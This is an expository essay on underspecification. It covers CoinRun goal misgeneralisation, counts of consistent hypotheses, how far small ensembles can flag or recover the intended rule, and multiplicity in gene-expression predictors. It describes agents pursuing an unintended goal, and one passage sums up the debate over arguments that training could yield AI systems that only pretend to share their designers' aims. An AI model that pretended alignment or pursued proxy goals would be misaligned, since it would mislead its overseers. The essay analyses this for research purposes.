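# Many consistent hypotheses, few ensemble members: what a small ensemble can and cannot cover

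## Training data that several features explain equally well

A machine learning system that learns from labelled examples fits a function that reproduces the labels, but often the examples do not settle which function to fit. If water appears in every training photograph of a duck and in no others, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the water make identical predictions on all the photographs, and further training on them cannot separate the two rules. The rules disagree only on other pictures, such as a duck on grass or an empty lake. Researchers call this condition underspecification. It matters whenever people use a model in conditions its training examples did not include. One proposed remedy is to train several models on the same data, in the hope that they learn different rules, including the right one.

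### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple platform video game that researchers built to measure how well learned behaviour carries over to new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the player's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. A computer agent learns the game by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

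Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. In testing, they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they ran to the right end and generally ignored the coin. This failure, in which agents keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue an unintended goal, is now known as goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct throughout. The agents failed because reaching the coin and reaching the right end always happened together in the training levels.

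A plain success rate can hide this, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. They attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Its play supports this explanation, since in one level it jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

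"Go right" is only one of the unintended rules that fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues noted that the agent might instead have learned to head for the tall wall at the end, and tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent carried on through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. However, their training method uses both an "actor", which selects the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So at least three features accounted for the reward during training: the coin, the wall and the rightward direction. A single training run tied the actor to the direction and the critic to the wall, neither of which was intended.

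*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication that confirmed the failure and its cause. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the example to explain goal misgeneralisation.

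Both cures add training levels in which the coin is not at the right-hand end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the search for such levels part of training. An adversary keeps choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, so an agent that ignores the true goal soon faces levels where doing so lowers its reward. The paper proves that an agent close to optimal under this scheme stays close to optimal, for the true goal, on any mixture of the available levels. In its grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type did better than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. The proof assumes that the designers can train on levels that distinguish the true goal from the alternatives, and that the reward is reliable there.

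### What decides when the data do not

If no training example separates the coin from the right-hand end, the choice between them depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning algorithm to prefer some rules that fit the data over others. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Langosco and colleagues argue that proxies for the intended goal are common in complex environments, so whether an agent learns one depends mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm.

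Those biases are hard to guess in advance. In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In a much larger study of the same kind, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some in one stage and some in two. They then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to favour shape over colour. Their choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Preferences from the first training stage also survived the second. In both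 studies, the training data left the choice between colour and shape open, and the details of the set-up determined which one the agents favoured.

This also happens in image classifiers. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several features, such as colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the trained networks on images in which the features corresponded to different labels. Three network designs all relied almost exclusively on colour. On photographs of faces, where the features were ethnicity, gender and age, the networks relied most on ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues attribute these preferences to simplicity, arguing that training is more likely to end at a simple rule because far more parameter settings correspond to a simple rule than to a complicated one.

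### Two cues and four hypotheses

The set-up of Scimeca and colleagues reduces to a small example that is easy to work through by hand. Suppose each input has k features that take the value yes or no, and the label is also yes or no. In every training example all k features equal the label:

c₁ = c₂ = … = cₖ = y

Each feature is then a *cue*, a feature that predicts every training label by itself. However many training examples there are, in each one the cues are either all yes with the label yes or all no with the label no. After training, the cues can conflict on an input, which is then called a *mixed input*. CoinRun fits this form with k = 2 if the label is "reward" and the two cues are "the agent is at the coin" and "the agent is at the right-hand end". Placing the coin in the middle of a level creates mixed inputs.

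A *consistent hypothesis* is a function from inputs to labels that fits all the training data. With two cues there are two mixed patterns, and the training data don't determine the label for either. Each can be labeled yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 consistent hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Both cues yes (in training) | Both cues no (in training) | First yes, second no (mixed) | First no, second yes (mixed) |
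|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cue | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second cue | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both | yes | no | no | no |
| Either | yes | no | yes | yes |

Every row has the same entries in the two training columns, so no amount of training data of this kind can favour one row over another. In CoinRun, the four rows are reward for the coin wherever it is, reward for the right-hand end with or without a coin, reward only for a coin at the right-hand end, and reward for whichever of the two the agent reaches. The designers meant the "first cue" row, but the agent behaved according to "second cue".

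The set of all consistent hypotheses within a given class of functions is the *version space*. The term goes back to *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which presented a method guaranteed to find every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and applied it to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The size of the version space depends on the class. If only single cues count as hypotheses, the version space for k = 2 has two members. If any function of the two cues counts, it has four, and the number climbs steeply as k rises. If the function may also depend on the rest of the input, there are many more, since two inputs with the same mixed pattern could then receive different answers.

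*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a parallel definition for agents that pursue goals, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that optimises the unintended objective once conditions change. The lemma does not give the probability of this outcome, which again depends on inductive bias.

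### Flagging and recovery

An *ensemble* is a set of M models, called *members*, trained on the same data. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, name two uses for an ensemble whose members fit the training data but differ elsewhere. Users can pick out the member they want with a few correct labels from the new conditions, or keep the whole ensemble and treat its disagreements as a measure of uncertainty. The first use requires *recovery*, which means having the intended hypothesis, or a close match to it, among the members. The second relies on *flagging*, which means noticing that consistent hypotheses disagree on an input, so that a person can step in or the system can hold back.

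The number of members an ensemble needs depends on its job, as the table already shows for two cues. To flag a mixed input, an ensemble needs two members that answer it differently. "First cue" and "second cue" answer both mixed patterns differently, so together they flag every mixed input. So do "both" and "either", the extreme hypotheses of this version space, which answer yes least often and most often. Each of the other four possible pairs agrees on one of the mixed patterns and misses it. For instance, "first cue" and "both" each answer no when only the second cue is present. Any three different members include one of the two pairs that flag every mixed input, so three are always enough for flagging, while two are enough if they are well chosen.

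Recovery requires more members than flagging. If nothing is known about which of the four hypotheses the designers intended, only an ensemble with all four is sure to contain it. A pair that flags every mixed input may still fail at recovery. If the designers meant "first cue" and the members are "both" and "either", every mixed input raises a flag, but each member gives the wrong answer on one of the two mixed patterns. How often each member agrees with the intended hypothesis depends on how often each pattern occurs in use. If all four patterns in the table are equally common, each member agrees with it on three quarters of inputs.

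All of this requires the members to differ. If all ten members learn "second cue", they never disagree, so they flag nothing, and "second cue" is the only rule they recover. Inductive bias pushes models trained in the same way towards the same rule.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies a single CoinRun agent that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved results. But the methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made mistakes, and further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. A model that has settled on one cue may hold no information about the others, and then its internal state cannot reveal a conflict between them. This is a reason to use a second model to flag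 such conflicts.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to recover the intended goal. Their agent collected images from 50 levels with displaced coins, without any reward. An algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, corresponding to "reach the right end" and "get the coin". A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the coin. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. A variant that skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two functions reached 65.42%. The algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders could not check how much the result depended on choices suited to this one game. Recovery was also easy in one respect, because there were only two candidates and a single yes/no answer from a person could decide between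 them.

That choice was possible only because the right candidate was on offer. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, make the point in general terms for methods that first find several hypotheses and then select one: if the search misses the intended hypothesis, no selection afterwards can make up for it. Most of their own experiments used between two and five hypotheses, and one went up to 64. They also argue that a sufficiently flexible model class may require exponentially many hypotheses before one of them comes close to the intended one. Applied to cues, this is the counting argument against small ensembles, and it is a claim to be tested:

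The number of hypotheses that fit the training data grows exponentially with the number of cues, but an ensemble has perhaps five or ten members. It must therefore leave out nearly all of these hypotheses, most likely including the intended one.

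## How fast the number of consistent hypotheses grows

The argument against small ensembles rests on the number of consistent hypotheses, which depends on what counts as a hypothesis. With ten cues, there are 10 consistent hypotheses if a learner may rely on only one cue, and 1,023 if it may require any chosen set of cues to be present together. If it may respond to the cues in any way, the count has 308 digits. An ensemble of ten could include every single-cue hypothesis, but only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

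### Counting hypotheses for k cues

An input with k yes/no cues has one of 2^k patterns. The training examples contain only two of them, all yes and all no, which leaves 2^k − 2 mixed patterns without a label. A consistent hypothesis assigns a label to each of these mixed patterns.

Suppose there are k cues, and each hypothesis outputs yes exactly when every cue in a particular set is yes. Each cue is either in the set or not, so there are 2^k possible sets, or 2^k − 1 without the empty one. Two different sets always give different rules, because one of them, S, contains a cue that the other, T, lacks. When only the cues in T are yes, the rule for T outputs yes and the rule for S outputs no.

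The rule could also require only t of the cues in the set. A set of s cues allows s values of t, from 1 (any of them) to s (all of them). Adding these up over all the sets gives k × 2^(k−1) rules, which is 12 for three cues and 5,120 for ten.

If any yes/no function of the cues counts as a hypothesis, each mixed pattern can receive either answer independently of the others. The number of functions that fit the data is then 2 multiplied by itself once for every mixed pattern:

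2^(2^k − 2)

| Cues (k) | Mixed patterns (2^k − 2) | Non-empty sets of cues (2^k − 1) | Functions that fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 64 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 2^30, about 1.07 billion |
| 10 | 1,022 | 1,023 | 2^1022, about 4.5 × 10^307 |

Each new cue roughly doubles the number of sets of cues, so that number grows exponentially. The number of functions grows doubly exponentially, because each new cue squares it and then multiplies it by four. The new cue can be yes or no alongside each old mixed pattern, which doubles the number of mixed patterns and so squares the number of functions. The factor of four comes from two more mixed patterns, which arise when the new cue disagrees with the other cues in either training pattern.

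With three cues, a ten-member ensemble could include a rule for each of the seven sets. With five cues, it could include at most 10 of the 31 set rules, and about one in a hundred million of the functions.

Many of these functions are strange. For example, one of the 64 functions for three cues answers yes when exactly one cue is yes and no when exactly two are. We can reasonably exclude such functions by requiring that changing a cue from no to yes never changes the answer from yes to no. This leaves 18 of the 64: the 12 threshold rules, three of the form "this cue, and at least one of the other two", and three of the form "this cue, or both of the others".

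With ten cues, the requirement helps much less. There are 252 patterns with exactly five cues at yes. A function that answers no to every pattern with fewer than five cues at yes, and yes to every pattern with more, meets the requirement whatever it answers on those 252. At least 2^252 functions, or about 7 × 10^75, therefore meet it.

### The same count for any set of new inputs

Benoit and colleagues make the argument without mentioning cues. Suppose the hypothesis class includes every possible labelling of the inputs, as they assume neural networks do. The training data then determine only the labels of the training inputs, so the consistent hypotheses include all q^m ways of labelling m new inputs with q classes. For 100 new photographs and ten classes, that is 10^100 labellings. The table above is the special case with q = 2 and one new input for each mixed pattern, so m = 2^k − 2.

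This is the basis of their claim about exponentially many hypotheses. They don't calculate how many members an ensemble would need, but a simple bound supports them. With five cues, we can call a member close if it agrees with the intended hypothesis on at least 27 of the 30 mixed patterns, or 90%. Each member is then close to 4,526 functions: itself, 30 that differ from it on one pattern, 435 that differ on two and 4,060 that differ on three. So M members can be close to at most 4,526 × M functions, and covering all 2^30 takes at least 237,239 members. With ten cues and the same 90% threshold, it takes more than 2^542.

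The number of members needed falls sharply only when the required accuracy drops to chance. If two members give opposite answers on every new input, any intended hypothesis agrees with one of them on at least half of the inputs, so the better of the two is guaranteed at least 50% accuracy. For any fixed margin above 50%, the number of members needed grows exponentially with m.

### Diverse hypotheses that all fail

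Benoit and colleagues prove that several hypotheses can fit the training data and disagree widely on new inputs without any of them doing better than guessing. Choosing members that differ widely therefore does not always make up for leaving some consistent hypotheses out of the ensemble.

According to their Proposition 2, for N new inputs with yes/no labels and any intended hypothesis, there are 2N − 1 other hypotheses that agree with it, and with each other, on at most half of the inputs. With four inputs, there are seven such hypotheses.

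The cue example with k = 3 contains such a case. Suppose the designers intended "first cue", and consider four mixed patterns, each listing the values of the three cues in order: yes-no-no, no-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes.

| Hypothesis | yes-no-no | no-yes-no | yes-no-yes | no-yes-yes | Inputs on which it agrees with "first cue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cue | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
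| First cue (intended) | yes | no | yes | no | 4 |
| Opposite of third cue | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| First and third differ | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| All cues | no | no | no | no | 2 |
| Second cue | no | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| Third cue | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| First and third match | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |

The names describe the answers on these four patterns. On the training patterns, every hypothesis in the table gives the training label.

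If +1 stands for yes and −1 for no, the upper four rows form a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. The lower four rows are the upper four with every answer reversed. Reversing a row swaps its agreements and disagreements with the other rows, so it still agrees with each of them in half of the columns, and it agrees with its original in none. Any two of the eight rows therefore agree on two inputs or on none. Without "first cue", seven hypotheses remain, as diverse as the proposition requires. Six of them are right on two of the four inputs, and "second cue" is right on none.

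An ensemble of these seven would succeed at flagging because two of its members, "any cue" and "all cues", disagree on all four inputs. It would fail at recovery, even though it contains two of the three single cues.

The general proof uses a Hadamard matrix with N rows, again with the reversed rows added, which makes 2N rows. The intended hypothesis may not be among them, but we can pick any row, find the columns where it differs from the intended hypothesis, and flip the answers in those columns in every row. This turns the chosen row into the intended hypothesis. It doesn't change how many inputs any two rows agree on, because two rows match in a column after the flip exactly when they matched before. The other 2N − 1 rows therefore each agree with the intended hypothesis on at most half of the inputs.

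Benoit and colleagues state the proposition for a set of any size N, but their proof needs a Hadamard matrix of that size. Such matrices exist for every power of two, and beyond N = 2 they can exist only when N is a multiple of four. The claim is false for three inputs. It would require six answer patterns, including the intended one, that each differ from every other in at least two of the three places, but at most four patterns can differ that much. This matters little for the argument, since anyone can trim a test set to a suitable size. Benoit and colleagues also prove a similar result for more than two classes, when the number of classes q is prime and N is a power of q. There are then qN − 1 hypotheses that are each right on at most a fraction 1/q of the inputs, and any two of them agree on at most that fraction.

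Coding theory, the study of sets of messages that stay distinguishable when errors occur, also limits how many members an ensemble can have if they must disagree. If every two labellings in a set agree on at most half of N inputs, the set contains at most 2N labellings. With ten cues, an ensemble whose members disagree this much on the mixed patterns can have at most 2,044 members, but guaranteeing a 90% match takes more than 2^542. Requiring this much disagreement therefore rules out full coverage, whatever ensemble size is allowed.

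The proposition shows only that such a set of hypotheses exists, and Benoit and colleagues do not claim that a training procedure would find one. They point out that earlier work on training for disagreement usually found two hypotheses sufficient on data sets with far more than two inputs. They infer that the hypotheses found in practice are both diverse and biased by the learning algorithm towards ones that carry over to new conditions.

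### Classes with fewer hypotheses

The count q^m applies to a class that can label the new inputs in every possible way. Many classes cannot. A set of inputs is shattered by a class, in the language of learning theory, when the class contains a function for every one of the possible yes/no labellings of the set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set for which this happens. If a class has VC dimension d, the number of ways in which it can label m inputs is at most

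1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of m. This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972, shortly after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For a fixed d the bound grows like m^d, which is polynomial in m. With d = 5 and m = 100 it is about 79 million, while an unrestricted class has 2^100 labellings, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

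The proof shows that a collection of labellings always shatters at least as many subsets of the inputs as it has labellings, counting the empty subset. A single labelling shatters the empty subset. In a larger collection, some labellings label some input x yes and others label it no, which splits the collection into two groups. By induction, the claim holds for each group, since each is smaller. Neither group can shatter a subset containing x, because all its labellings agree on x. If both groups shatter the same subset, the whole collection shatters that subset and also the subset with x added, so it shatters at least as many subsets as the two groups' totals combined. A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d inputs, so it has at most as many labellings as there are subsets of size d or less.

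The lemma limits how fast the number of labellings grows as new inputs are added, but not as cues are added. The rules "answer yes if every cue in this set is yes" have VC dimension k − 1, yet there are 2^k − 1 of them. The class of all consistent functions has VC dimension 2^k − 2, the full number of mixed patterns, so the lemma rules out no labellings. Large neural networks are probably closer to this second case, at least for data sets of ordinary size, since Benoit and colleagues note that deep networks can fit even random labels. Even when the bound does apply, a polynomial number of labellings may be far more than ten.

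### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers there is an exact count. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and answers according to the sign of the total. Geometrically, it divides the inputs with a flat surface, a hyperplane. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered N points in d dimensions and hyperplanes through the origin. He assumed that the points are in general position, which here means that no d of them lie on a common hyperplane through the origin. The number of yes/no labellings that a hyperplane can then produce, out of 2^N, is

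C(N, d) = 2 × [1 + (N − 1) + … + the number of ways to choose d − 1 items from N − 1]

Here and below, C(N, d) is Cover's count, not the binomial coefficient. Four points in three dimensions allow 14 of the 16 labellings, and ten points allow 92 of the 1,024.

Cover credits the result to several earlier authors. His own proof adds the points one at a time. Each labelling that a hyperplane can produce on the first N points extends to the next point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if some hyperplane that produces it also passes through the new point, because a small tilt then puts the point on either side. Passing through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so there are C(N, d − 1) such labellings, and

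C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Up to N = d, every labelling is possible. At N = 2d exactly half are, and for large d the possible share drops quickly from nearly all to nearly none around that point. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) extends this "separating capacity" of 2d points to families of curved surfaces with d adjustable parameters. With 100 points and ten weights, about 3.8 trillion labellings are possible, again far below 2^100 and far above the size of any ensemble.

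The proof also gives the probability that the training data leave a new point open. Cover calls a point ambiguous if two hyperplanes both fit the training labels and classify the point differently. This happens exactly when some fitting hyperplane passes through the point. If every labelling that a hyperplane can produce is equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is therefore

C(N, d − 1) / C(N, d)

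For large d, this stays close to 1 until the number of training points N reaches twice the number of weights d. It then falls approximately as 1/(N/d − 1), which is one half at N = 3d and one ninth at N = 10d. Cover concluded that a linear classifier needs many training examples before its answers on new points are likely to be determined. He restricted this conclusion to random labels and did not account for the clustering of real categories or any tendency of training algorithms to place the hyperplane midway between them.

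The assumption of general position matters more for cues. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, every training input is a row of +1s or a row of −1s, and a linear classifier through the origin fits all of them as long as its weights add up to more than zero. Every training example imposes this same condition, so a million examples narrow the choice no further than one does. Every mixed input is ambiguous, because a classifier with a large weight on one of the cues at +1 outputs yes, and a classifier with a large weight on one of the cues at −1 outputs no. The fall in Cover's probability depends on training points that vary independently, and perfectly matching cues remove that variation.

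Restricting the class to linear rules still shrinks it a great deal. With ten cues, a linear rule with a threshold has eleven adjustable numbers and classifies 1,024 patterns, so Cover's formula gives an upper limit of about 7 × 10^23 rules. (Points that are not in general position can only lower the number.) There are 4.5 × 10^307 unrestricted functions, but an ensemble of ten covers a negligible part of either class.

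### A count is not a probability

The usual counting argument ends with the claim that the ensemble "most likely" misses the intended hypothesis. This claim assumes that every consistent hypothesis is equally likely to be learned, or equally likely to be intended, and the count supports neither assumption.

Critics raised this objection in a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers had argued that training might well produce AI systems that only pretend to share their designers' aims, because many more goals would lead a system to pretend than to be sincere. The critics replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. For example, there are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers when adding two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. The number of functions that fit a training set of about a thousand questions is 19,999 raised to a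 power of nearly 100 million, and almost all of them answer nearly every other question wrongly. Yet networks trained on such problems learn to add numbers they have not seen. Larger networks can represent more of the bad functions, so by the counting argument they should generalise worse, but they usually do not.

The critics objected to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probabilities when nobody has a reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In the cue example with three cues, the same training data give a learner a 1 in 3 chance of picking "first cue" if all single cues are equally likely, 1 in 7 if all sets of cues are, and 1 in 64 if all functions are.

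The evidence on inductive bias also supports the critics. In both CoinRun and the image classifiers that relied on colour, training favoured a few of the available hypotheses, and which ones it favoured had little to do with how many others there were. But training can favour the wrong hypothesis, as it did in CoinRun. The critics' objection therefore removes a reason to expect an ensemble to miss the intended hypothesis, but gives no reason to expect the ensemble to include it.

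A more careful counting argument would weight the hypotheses. Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by counting parameter settings instead of functions. If training chose among parameter settings roughly evenly, such a count would approximate a probability. How evenly it chooses is an empirical question that the number of functions doesn't help to answer.

In reply to the critics, a guarantee has to hold for improbable hypotheses too. Suppose someone claims that an ensemble of ten will contain a close match to any intended hypothesis that fits the data. Counting is enough to refute this, with no assumptions about probability. Ten members can be close to only a limited number of functions, and if the class contains more than that, at least one function that could be the intended one is far from all ten. With five cues and the 90% standard, the ten members are close to at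 most 45,260 of the 1.07 billion functions.

A network can also learn the improbable hypotheses. Researchers have trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new examples, by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples as well. Ordinary training avoided these solutions, although they often lay nearby in parameter space. The training data cannot rule these solutions out, so a guarantee that excludes them must rest on a property of the training method.

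To estimate the chance that an ensemble includes a member close to the intended hypothesis, we have to look at how training behaves. If each independently trained member has probability p of ending close to that hypothesis, the chance that all M members miss it is (1 − p)^M. If p is one in five, 14 members give a better than 95% chance of at least one match. If p is one in a hundred, that takes 299 members. These figures are the same whether the class contains 64 functions or 2^1022. If p is zero, as it may be for an agent that always learns to run right, adding more members trained in the same way doesn't help.

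## How many interchangeable features real data contain

The counts so far assume that each of the k cues predicts every training label. CoinRun's levels and the image sets of Scimeca and colleagues have this property by design. Real data rarely contain perfect cues, but they often contain many features that predict about equally well, and many combinations of features with nearly the same accuracy. The most detailed measurements come from studies of gene activity in cancer.

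### Breiman's regression example

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His main example is linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. If the equation uses five of 30 available variables, there are 142,506 ways to choose them. The usual practice is to keep the equation with the lowest error, but according to Breiman, many others generally have an error within 1% of it. He wrote out three such equations. Together they use 14 of the 30 variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation is chosen.

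Those equations are an illustration, but Breiman also reported experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a decision tree that looked quite different but had almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three input features, changing the random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. So different models can fit a data set equally well even when it has few features.

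Breiman suggested averaging many competing models as one possible remedy. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which the average of many models, each using four of 15 variables, was significantly more accurate on a test set than a single four-variable model. That improvement was on new examples like the training examples, so we can't infer from it whether any one member uses the intended variables.

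### Seventy genes out of thousands

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. In the early 2000s, several groups used such measurements to predict which breast cancer patients would survive, and published lists of the genes they used. The lists had few genes in common, and one list of 456 genes shared only 17 with another of 231.

The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and methods, which could explain the mismatch. To remove these differences, *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) applied a single method to a single data set of 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. The outcome was whether a patient went more than five years without metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other organs. The method ranked the genes by their correlation with this outcome in a training group of 77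 patients, built a classifier from the top 70 genes, and tested it on the other 19 patients.

Ein-Dor and colleagues then moved down the ranking and built a classifier from each further block of 70 genes. Seven of these classifiers, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did. Because the blocks don't overlap, these eight predictors have no genes in common. In more than 70% of 1,000 random divisions of the patients, at least one lower block matched or beat the top block, and on average about four did.

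The ranking was unstable. Two training groups of 77 drawn from the same 96 patients have at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. With a resampling method that better imitates independent groups of patients, the overlap fell to 12.2. Two random lists of 70 would share fewer than one gene on average, so the rankings contain some information, but not enough to determine a single list.

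Ein-Dor and colleagues attribute this to the large number of genes related to survival. They identified 1,234 such genes and expected up to a tenth of them to be false positives. These genes' correlations with survival differ only slightly, and in a group of 77 patients chance shifts a correlation by about 0.1. The genes that stood out had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, so chance could easily reorder them.

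### Similar accuracy is a weaker property than a perfect cue

None of these gene sets is a cue in the strict sense. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability* reports an area under the curve of about 0.7 for the 70-gene predictor, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. "As good as the top 70" is also a coarse comparison, because with 19 test patients, one extra mistake changes the error rate by more than five percentage points.

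Predictors of similar accuracy can disagree about individual patients. *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer* (Haibe-Kains, Desmedt and colleagues, 2008) tested three predictors on the same 198 untreated patients and found that the predictions agreed for 135 (68%). In another comparison, of nine predictors on seven data sets, fewer than half of the individual predictions agreed. Unlike perfect cues, which never conflict on training data, the gene predictors conflict on ordinary patients. Those patients' outcomes eventually become known, so a large enough study could show which predictor is better.

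The number of examples needed to tell two features apart depends on how much they differ in how often they match the label. Suppose one feature always matches the label and another matches it 99% of the time. The second has a 37% chance of matching every label in 100 training examples, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance in 1,000. Small samples therefore make features look more interchangeable than they are.

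Interchangeable features can hide which features matter. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (Helmbold and Long, 2012) simulated 100,000 yes/no variables, of which 1,000 each matched the label (or its opposite) with probability 0.6 and the other 99,000 were noise. Each classifier was trained on 100 examples and gave a vote to every variable that matched the labels often enough. The best classifiers were more than 90% accurate, although the vast majority of their variables were noise.

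About 540 of the relevant variables will match at least 60 of the 100 labels, directly or in reverse. Each noise variable has only about a 6% chance of doing so, but there are 99,000 of them, so about 5,600 will. The lists of voting variables from two such samples would be very different, and most of the entries in both would be noise. This example concerns weak predictors, though. A noise variable rarely matches every label, because each further example halves the chance that it does. Among 10,000 independent noise variables, about ten would match every label in a training set of ten examples, and most likely none would in a set of 20.

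### Listing the smallest sufficient sets

If the multiplicity came only from small samples, it would disappear as data accumulated. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) tested this in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* by looking for Markov boundaries. A set of genes is a Markov boundary if no other gene adds information about the outcome once the genes in the set are known, and no gene can be dropped without losing this property.

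An outcome can have two different Markov boundaries even with unlimited data. In one example, {A, C} and {B, C} are both Markov boundaries for the same outcome, although A and B are not copies of each other. Suppose A and B each take the values 0, 1 and 2. A equals 2 exactly when B does, and otherwise each is independently 0 or 1 at random, so neither determines the other. If the outcome depends only on C and on whether A equals 2, then B is as useful as A, however many patients are sampled.

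The TIE* algorithm first finds one Markov boundary. It then removes some of that boundary's variables, searches the remaining data again, and keeps a new set if it predicts as well as the first. It stops when it has no removals left to try. On simulated data built to contain 72 such sets, TIE* found all 72, with 30 variables and with 1,000. A simpler method that discards every variable it has already used found only one, because all the sets shared a variable.

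They then generated artificial datasets that closely mimic real gene-expression data, with 300 to 30,000 samples each. TIE* listed fewer sets as the number of samples grew, which is the small-sample effect, but it still listed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 samples onwards. Excluding sets that contained another listed set left between 53 and 279. So even very large samples left more sets than an ordinary ensemble has members, although far fewer than the number of functions in the k-cue example.

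Results on real data were similar. Statnikov and Aliferis applied TIE* to six pairs of cancer data sets, finding gene sets in one data set of each pair and testing them in the other, which came from a different laboratory or type of equipment. In five of the six pairs, the sets matched the best average accuracy of any method compared, and in the sixth they fell negligibly short. In a further test on protein measurements for ovarian cancer, TIE* found hundreds of sets with an area under the curve between 0.95 and 0.98. Of these examples, this one comes closest to the cue assumption, though Statnikov and Aliferis describe the experiment as preliminary.

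The problem also occurs outside biology. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) compares TIE* with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets from a range of fields, and describes data with several Markov boundaries as common in practice.

### One choice from each group

The number of smallest sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, and a simple model shows how. Suppose the features fall into g groups. The m features within a group are fully interchangeable, and each group supplies information that the others lack. A smallest sufficient set then takes exactly one feature from each group. There are m choices for the first group, m for the second, and so on, which gives

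m × m × … × m = m^g

sets. With ten groups of three, that is 3^10 = 59,049 sets from only 30 features. No other way of dividing 30 features into groups gives more. If the groups differ in size, their sizes are multiplied. In the example with A, B and C, the groups are {A, B} and {C}, so there are 2 × 1 = 2 sets.

If Breiman's 30 variables fell into five groups of six interchangeable variables, there would be 6^5 = 7,776 equally good five-variable equations, about one in 18 of all those possible. The k-cue example is the opposite extreme, a single group with k members. Each cue is sufficient alone, so there are only k smallest sets, and the exponential growth comes from the many ways a rule can combine cues. Combinations also matter with the ten groups of three, where letting a rule use any non-empty selection from each group raises the number of feature sets from 3^10 to 7^10, or about 282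 million.

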